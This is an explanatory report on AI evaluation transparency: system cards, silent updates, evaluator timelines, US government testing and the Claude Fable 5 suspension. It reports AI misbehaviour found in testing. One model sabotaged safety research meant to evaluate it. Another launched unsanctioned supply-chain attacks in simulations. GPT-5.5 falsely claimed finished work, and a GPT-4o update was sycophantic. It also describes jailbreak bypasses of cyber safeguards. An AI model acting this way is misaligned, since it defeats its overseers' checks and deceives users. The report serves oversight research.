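Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, measured how much detail system cards give about tests for chemical and biological risks. They chose three of the fullest reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version). They compared each test with STREAM, a checklist of what outside experts need to know to judge a result. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, then all three discussed the disagreements. They also invited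 the companies to object.

At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but no single test met that many. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. No report gave an example question, a full description of the elicitation, or the findings that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

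Such gaps can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made the results look like a moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI's system card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an easier form of the virology test, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which helped to create the test, later gave both models the harder form, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

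Longer system cards have not solved the problem. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest scores, because these depend on internal test setups, large computing budgets or settings that the API doesn't offer.

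The card did include bad news. In tests by the UK AISI, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to evaluate it. Its resistance to prompt injection and its handling of self-harm had also worsened. CAISS complains that Anthropic gave these findings little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, and it found comparable declines in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documents. It also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google do about competitors' scores and about test questions that had leaked into the training data.

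Customers who read the whole card could have acted on the declines, for instance by keeping the model away from untrusted web pages, but those who read only the headlines probably wouldn't have known to. The CAISS analysis could have helped them, but it came out while both models were out of service under a US government order.

### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. xAI (2025) states that its risk framework complies with the act.

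This deadline would have ruled out the gaps of 2025 for any model above the size limit. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, but not when it hands the model over mainly for evaluation. A preview for selected customers can therefore count as deployment. The act sets no deadline for publishing results a developer gets after launch. Developers could also dispute whether the deadline applies to products like GPT-5.4 Pro, because extra computing doesn't obviously make a model new or substantially modified.

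New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to follow the Californian text closely, including the deadline.

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a deadline for reporting to the regulator but not to the public. A developer that has signed the code gives the AI Office a full report by the time the model goes on the European market. The developer may take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report first. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European customers may learn more from the reports California requires.

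### How a model changes under the same name

A detailed system card published on time can still mislead readers if the hosted service changes afterwards. The developer can retrain the model, compress it to make it cheaper to run, or send some requests to a different model. It can also keep the same model and change the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), the filters, the sources that the model searches or the amount of computing it spends on an answer. Any of these changes can make the service safer or more dangerous, and the developer can make them without renaming the service.

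xAI made such a change within days of launching Grok 4. The model had been searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Nolan reports that xAI responded by adjusting the prompts. In the August card, xAI states that instructions in the system prompt sharply reduce deception and political bias. It also states that the results are for the versions "now available". The 43% on MASK is therefore a figure for Grok 4 with its August instructions, and the version that people used on 9 July may have lied more or less often. xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products, so outsiders could at least see some of what had changed.

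Other changes are harder to see. CAISS found that Anthropic's new models have an added background safeguard that lowers their performance on advanced tasks without explicitly notifying the user. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) promises in its Grok 4.5 card to "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." This would be valuable to customers but hard for them to check.

Developers acknowledge that their models change. OpenAI lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A reader who compares scores from an older model's card and a newer model's card could therefore be looking at two versions of the older model as well as the newer model.

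Customers who want a stable model can often request a snapshot, a fixed version that usually has a date in its name. Many instead use an alias, a general name that the developer can point to a new snapshot at any time. For example, the alias deepseek-chat pointed to ten successive documented releases over nineteen months. A company that tested deepseek-chat at the start of that period and never changed its own software would have been using a very different model by the end.

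In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how well outsiders can follow such changes. They define a silent update as one that materially affects what users see but that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies, and links between evaluations and versions. They also looked at seven companies that host other developers' models.

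The nine averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, with 8, and OpenAI highest, with 23.

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents fixed snapshots that customers can request | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
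| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders check that the model in service is the one it evaluated | 0 |

OpenAI's forty-page GPT-5 system card gives detailed safety scores for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but it doesn't specify which snapshot produced them. API customers can request a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but they can't tell from the card whether the scores apply to it. Anthropic came closest to providing this information, because it states that it ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but the figures may not describe the model on sale.

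One person did all the scoring. A co-author then audited the evidence for each score but didn't score the providers again, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The average of 44.4% is therefore approximate. The zero in the last row is probably more reliable, because a single counterexample would overturn it, and Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation and archived pages for one. The study measures what providers disclose, not how often they change their models, so a provider with a low score might rarely change them.

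### Using an old result

Suppose a bank reads a safeguard test result in a system card six months after launch. If there is a 10% chance each month that an unannounced change affects the behaviour tested, the result has only a 53% chance of still describing the service. The bank can't tell whether it does, and after a good result it has no particular reason to check whether a later change has weakened the safeguard.

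The obvious answer is to run the test again, but six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly restrict it, usually by banning use of the service to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

A second test can also show a change that never happened if different people do the scoring. Zhang and Esposito studied the AI interviewer Zara and found that two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Zara's real improvement over five months was smaller, at 0.53, and the raw scores looked almost flat because the stricter reviewer joined during that time. A bank that repeats a test should therefore have the new reviewers score some of the old answers too.

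The bank also needs to know who is hosting the model. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a result from one service may not apply to the other. The host also affects how long a result matters. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Knowing about a fault found in May would still have been useful to Amazon's customers, even though it would have been irrelevant to Anthropic's direct customers.

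Better records are technically possible. Replicate, another hosting company, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the version in service is identical to the one it tested. Abraham and Bucknall also suggest rules for when providers should disclose a change. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a part such as a filter or system prompt would go into a public log. They offer the thresholds only as illustrations and accept that providers could learn to keep their scores steady on the chosen tests while other behaviour changed.

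Until such records exist, results about safeguards will probably go out of date sooner than results about capability, because a developer can rewrite a filter or a system prompt in an afternoon. Six months after launch, the bank should therefore retest the safeguards first.

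## How long outside evaluations take to arrive

A bank that doesn't want to rely on a system card alone can wait for an outside evaluator's report. In 2024 it might have waited three or four months. Since August 2025, every new report on METR's list has come out by the day the model became generally available. But METR often has only two or three weeks to test a model, and reports from government evaluators still tend to arrive later.

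### Delays since 2024

The table compares each model's release date with the date an outside evaluator published its own report. The report dates come from METR's and AISI's lists and from CAISI's pages. Some developers summarised the results in their system cards first, so the public may have learned the main findings before these dates.

| Model | Evaluator | Release | Report | Delay in days | Tests before release? |
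|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | METR | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 86 | Unclear |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | METR | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 132 | Unclear |
| o1-preview | METR | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | AISI and CAISI's predecessor | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | METR | 22 October 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 101 | Unclear |
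| o1 | AISI and CAISI's predecessor | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 | Yes |
| o1 | METR | 5 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 57 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3 | METR | 26 December 2024 | 12 February 2025 | 48 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | METR | 20 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 44 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | Yes |
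| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | METR | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | April 2026 | 28 April to 5 May 2026 | At most 26 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Day not given | 1 May 2026 | Unknown | No |
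| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | 9 July 2026 (preview on 26 June) | 26 June 2026 | −13 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 | Yes |

The table leaves out METR's first report, from March 2023, and one from June 2025 that covers several DeepSeek and Qwen models with different release dates. The figure for GPT-5.5 is an upper limit. AISI's post is undated but appears between posts from 28 April and 5 May. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing pre-release versions until 9 April. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gives only the month of its tests, April 2026, so publication followed within a month of the first test.

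The longest delay was for METR's report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out eight days after Anthropic released the upgraded version. Since GPT-4.5, METR has published its reports on OpenAI's models on or before the day of general release, but its list has no launch-day report on an Anthropic model before Opus 5.5.

In three rows of the table, AISI finished its tests before the release and published its report afterwards, so the developer may have had the results in time. AISI and its American partner published their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model went on sale.

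AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company that let Astra work on its software in the first three weeks after release couldn't have taken this into account.

Even when an evaluator publishes its report on launch day, the developer may have had little time to respond to the results. According to miclchen, METR gave OpenAI preliminary results six days before launch for GPT-5 and five days before launch for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That might be enough time to change a filter or postpone the launch, but probably not to retrain the model and test it again.

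### How long a model stays in use

Whether a month is a long delay depends on the model's service life, the time during which it is in substantial use. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) gives release dates for four of Anthropic's Opus models: 4.7 on 16 April 2026, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September. With Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included, the gaps between successive models are 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, or 60 on average. Other developers have released models at a similar pace. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after it opened GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone, and the Chinese company Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after 59 days, going by the release date that NIST gives.

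By this measure, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 arrived just over halfway through the model's time as Z.ai's newest. A delay of 86 days, as with GPT-4o, would now be longer than any of the five gaps between Opus releases.

But some people keep using a model after its successor arrives. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Haiku on its own API for about 25 months, while OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API after about four and a half months. A model's service life therefore ranges from roughly two months, if customers switch at once, to more than two years, if they stay until the developer turns it off.

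A lower price can make customers switch models sooner. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Opus 5.5 outperformed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at a lower price a few weeks after Anthropic released those two models. A customer choosing only on quality and price would have had little reason to stay with either of them.

The value of a late result depends heavily on how many customers stay with the old model. As a rough example, suppose a successor arrives on day 60, 30% of the use stays with the old model, and the developer switches the old model off after a year. A result on day 31 would then arrive with 80% of the model's total use still to come, and a result on day 86 with 55%. If only 5% of the use stays, the figures are 59% and 19%. So a result that arrives three months late loses most of its value for repairs if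 customers move quickly, but only about half if many of them stay. The customers who stay may also be harder to reach, because they have less reason to read about an older model.

### What evaluators can do in a few days

Evaluators can report by launch day only if they get the model early enough or do less testing. Most seem to get less than the 20-business-day minimum in the EU's code of practice. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

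| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days of testing |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
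| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days |

All but the last two rows come from miclchen, who researched the list with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the original sources, so those figures are less certain than the last two, which come from METR. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* agrees that AISI had less than a week for Sonnet 4.5 and says Apollo Research did too. Only GPT-5 reaches 20 business days, and only if METR kept its access until launch. Many developers don't disclose how long outside evaluators had, so these models may not be typical.

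CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 gives some idea of how long a broad evaluation takes without a developer's deadline. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers, so they needed no permission from Z.ai. They tested its capabilities, its refusals of cyber and biology requests, and its resistance to prompt injection, and they reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to rule out errors in their setup. They finished 22 days after the release, or about 16 weekdays, and CAISI (2026) published the results nine days later. The EU's 20 days therefore seem reasonable for a broad evaluation, and three working days look far too short.

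Evaluators need time because they often have to adapt their tests to the model. *Expanding External Access* says that longer access lets them design tests for that model, fix faults in the tests and run them again. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also makes them less likely to report one that isn't there, which a developer should want too.

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it still needed to take a long time to develop. According to miclchen, Apollo received a first version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest. Giving no assessment was probably better than giving a hurried one that readers could have mistaken for approval, but it left customers without Apollo's view of the model.

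An evaluator can also save time by relying more on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic's scores covered far more than METR could have tested in ten days, but the conclusion depends heavily on figures from the company being assessed.

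METR (2026) ran five tasks on Opus 5.5 and described its evaluation as preliminary. It assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but not the model's alignment or Anthropic's compliance with its own risk thresholds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) correctly tells customers that METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. However, METR's report contains nothing about deceptive behaviour for customers who are worried about it.

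Starting earlier would give evaluators more time without delaying the launch, but they would have to test a less finished model. METR (2026) wrote down its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November, using the text from the system card. They were partly out of date by then, because METR had tested an early snapshot and had since completed a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic with much more inside information. METR refers readers to that assessment for its broader view.

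Longer access before release also has drawbacks for the developer. *Expanding External Access* mentions the staff needed to supervise the evaluators, possible leaks of trade secrets and disruption to the release schedule. If a developer would earn $5 million a day from a new model, postponing the launch by two weeks to give evaluators 20 business days instead of 10 would delay $70 million of revenue. The developer would delay much less revenue if it handed over a nearly finished model two weeks sooner and then gave the evaluators a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

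### Computing, access limits and company review

More days of access don't help much if evaluators can't run enough tests each day. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that evaluators often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its cap on requests. If a test needs 100,000 requests and the cap allows an evaluator 5,000 a day, the test takes 20 days however many staff the evaluator has. Raising the cap for a week could help more than adding a week of access under the old cap.

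Tests have also become more expensive. AISI has found that AI agents' scores, like those of the Pro models, depend on how much computing they are allowed to use, so setting a low limit to save money is risky. AISI has released a tool called optstop that cuts some of the waste by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

Test material can be expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from serious software flaws that nobody had published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A benchmark with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

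After the tests, the developer may review the report. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published, and METR accepted the same condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says both sides understood the Sol review to be a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries on Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final texts.

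It is unclear how many days these reviews add. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, according to miclchen, yet its report came out 39 days after the release. Analysis, writing and review could all have contributed to the delay.

Some outside work can't start until the developer has finished a document. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and the version of its sabotage risk report that METR reviewed is dated 11 February. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, 35 days after the release, so customers who read the February report waited about a month for an outside opinion on it. By then Anthropic had sent METR a revised report, dated 3 March, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. Anthropic could have avoided most of the delay by giving METR a draft before the launch.

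Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks seem to result from evaluators' dependence on companies' goodwill. Companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that publicly complains about a three-day window might get no access to the next model. Chan's argument fits the record but doesn't explain every delay, since CAISI took a month to publish even though it didn't need Z.ai's goodwill.

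### Government testing before release in the United States

The US government can ask for access in ways that a nonprofit can't. On 5 May 2026, NIST, the federal standards agency that includes CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 such evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that it can measure what the underlying model can do.

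A month later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies develop classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to "trusted partners", which can include operators of critical infrastructure. Officials had until 1 August to design this voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

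The American order sets a maximum of 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, while the EU sets a minimum of close to the same length. A developer could therefore give the government three days and stay within the order's limit. However, the American period ends earlier in the release process, before trusted partners get the model. If those partners use it for two weeks before the public does, the government could have its results up to six weeks before the general release.

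The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the process is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. The Center thinks OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic.

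This request is the reason for the table's only negative delay. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the preview began. The government approved a wider launch on 8 July, and Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave the general release date as 9 July. If OpenAI had launched openly on 26 June as planned, the delay would have been zero. Instead, most customers had 13 days to read the report before they could use the model, though METR had been unable to measure Sol's abilities reliably. OpenAI said it would continue testing during the preview, but it objected to making this kind of government access the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users.

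The framework itself doesn't give customers any results. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that it was complete, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published it by 10 September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished on 13 October and asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose some of its early access to American models, which would delay its results.

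The Federation of American Scientists worries that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the NSA's director both helps to set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the standards. It accepts that this would take more time but considers the delay manageable, because these centres already have the staff and secure facilities.

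CAISI is now CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center will lead unclassified evaluations and continue to make voluntary agreements with developers. Customers probably have the best chance of seeing its unclassified results.

### Evaluations that leave no date

The table of delays includes only evaluations that somebody carried out and published. It therefore has no entry for Apollo's missing assessment of Opus 4.6, for government tests whose results stay secret, or for most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations. CAISI's news page mainly lists assessments of Chinese models, most recently Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so an American bank can read more from its own government about Chinese models than about the American ones it is more likely to buy.

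Leaving out models that have no report makes the recent improvement look larger than it is. Anthropic released six Opus models from November 2025 to September 2026, and METR's list of model evaluations includes only the last of them, Opus 5.5. The average delay based on that list is zero, because the other five models aren't counted. A fairer method would treat each missing report as a delay that is still running. More than half of the delays would then have no end date, so even the median would be unknown.

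The list may be incomplete, since it also leaves out METR's published summaries on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. METR also covers some models in other ways, such as by reviewing the Opus 4.6 risk report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models that were already public, done as part of METR's regular updates. A model without a report at launch may therefore get some outside testing months later.

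If developers were more likely to block or postpone bad results, the published reports would be too reassuring as well as too few. There is no direct evidence that this happens, and METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders can't check without knowing which tests have taken place. Evaluators could at least make missing reports visible by announcing each evaluation when it starts, or on launch day if the model is unreleased, with the model's name and a date for the report.

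## Hosted models that were patched or withdrawn

A developer that learns of a fault in a hosted model can change the service for every user within hours, but it can't always show that the fix works. The table covers five findings from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI had both findings about GPT-5.5 before it released the model, so only customers learned of them late.

| Model | Finding | Who found it | Action | Retest | Known cost |
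|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Excessive flattery and agreement | Users and OpenAI staff | New instructions after 2 days; return to the old version from day 3 | None published | Loss of the update's other improvements |
| GPT-5.5 | A bypass that worked on every harmful cyber request tested | UK AISI | Repairs before release | AISI couldn't verify the final version | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | False claims of finished work in 29% of samples on one task | Apollo Research | None recorded | – | – |
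| Claude Fable 5 | A safeguard that weakened answers without telling users | Readers of the system card | Promise after 2 days to make it visible | – | Not disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5 | A bypass of the cyber safeguards | Amazon researchers | Suspension after 3 days; return with a new filter after 22 | By CAISI, according to Anthropic | 19 days without the model; more false alarms |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

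Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own teams had already spent thousands of hours looking for ways around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own system card described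 a bypass that AISI had developed within hours and extended to longer tasks within days. When Anthropic launched the model, it said it expected people to find more.

Researchers at Amazon found a bypass within two days of the launch and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or take the model down.

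A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m.

### Three accounts of the finding

The government treated the bypass as serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration's adviser David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce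 bureau in charge of export controls, said at a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

Amazon has said little in public, except that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. People familiar with the matter told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a shutdown.

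Anthropic considered the finding minor. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Both sides could be partly right, since Anthropic may have been willing to repair the model but not to withdraw it in the meantime.

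The best evidence for Anthropic's view is a comparison it ran with weaker models, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

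If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the suspension prevented little harm. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Someone with more time might have used the bypass to find flaws that no weaker model could. The officials who made the broader claim were anonymous. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reported, citing people close to the matter, that agencies in the same department had tested and approved Fable 5 days before its launch.

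The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of having links to China. If the developer had been on better terms with Washington, the same finding might have led only to a patch.

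### The new filter and its costs

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that anything that still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The lack of detail matters because attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic might notice them first, since it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate bypasses.

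CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Outside bodies retest few repairs, so this counts in the filter's favour. But the description comes from Anthropic and includes no scores. It also doesn't show how much the repair achieved, because the same words describe both versions.

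The new filter blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more, but even a small increase could affect a lot of people. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the reported technique. A filter that blocks 99 of those and wrongly flags an extra 1% of the rest would interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests a day, or roughly 100 for each bypass it blocked.

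When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that, in Anthropic's comparison, found the same flaws, so if the comparison is right, the filter denies attackers very little. Anthropic justifies the filter by what it calls a safety margin: it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter can get only those through, not the dangerous ones.

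Anthropic lost some goodwill over the false alarms. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also announced 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions.

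Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of the 84 days between its launch and the release of Fable 5.1, or 23% of its time as the newest Fable model. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to protect software. Helen Toner, who directs the research centre CSET, told The Irish Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because they cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence.

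### Whether a repair stops new variants

A filter that blocks 99% of attempts with one reported technique may do much worse against a modified version of that technique. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this under controlled conditions by giving several defences a few examples of each kind of attack, then measuring how often attacks of the same kind still succeeded and how often new variants did.

All the defences reduced the success of both the original attacks and their variants, and they improved as they received more examples. Methods that showed the examples to an AI filter, or retrained the filter on them, kept more of their effect against variants than two simple methods, which look for telltale patterns in the text or for similarity to known attacks.

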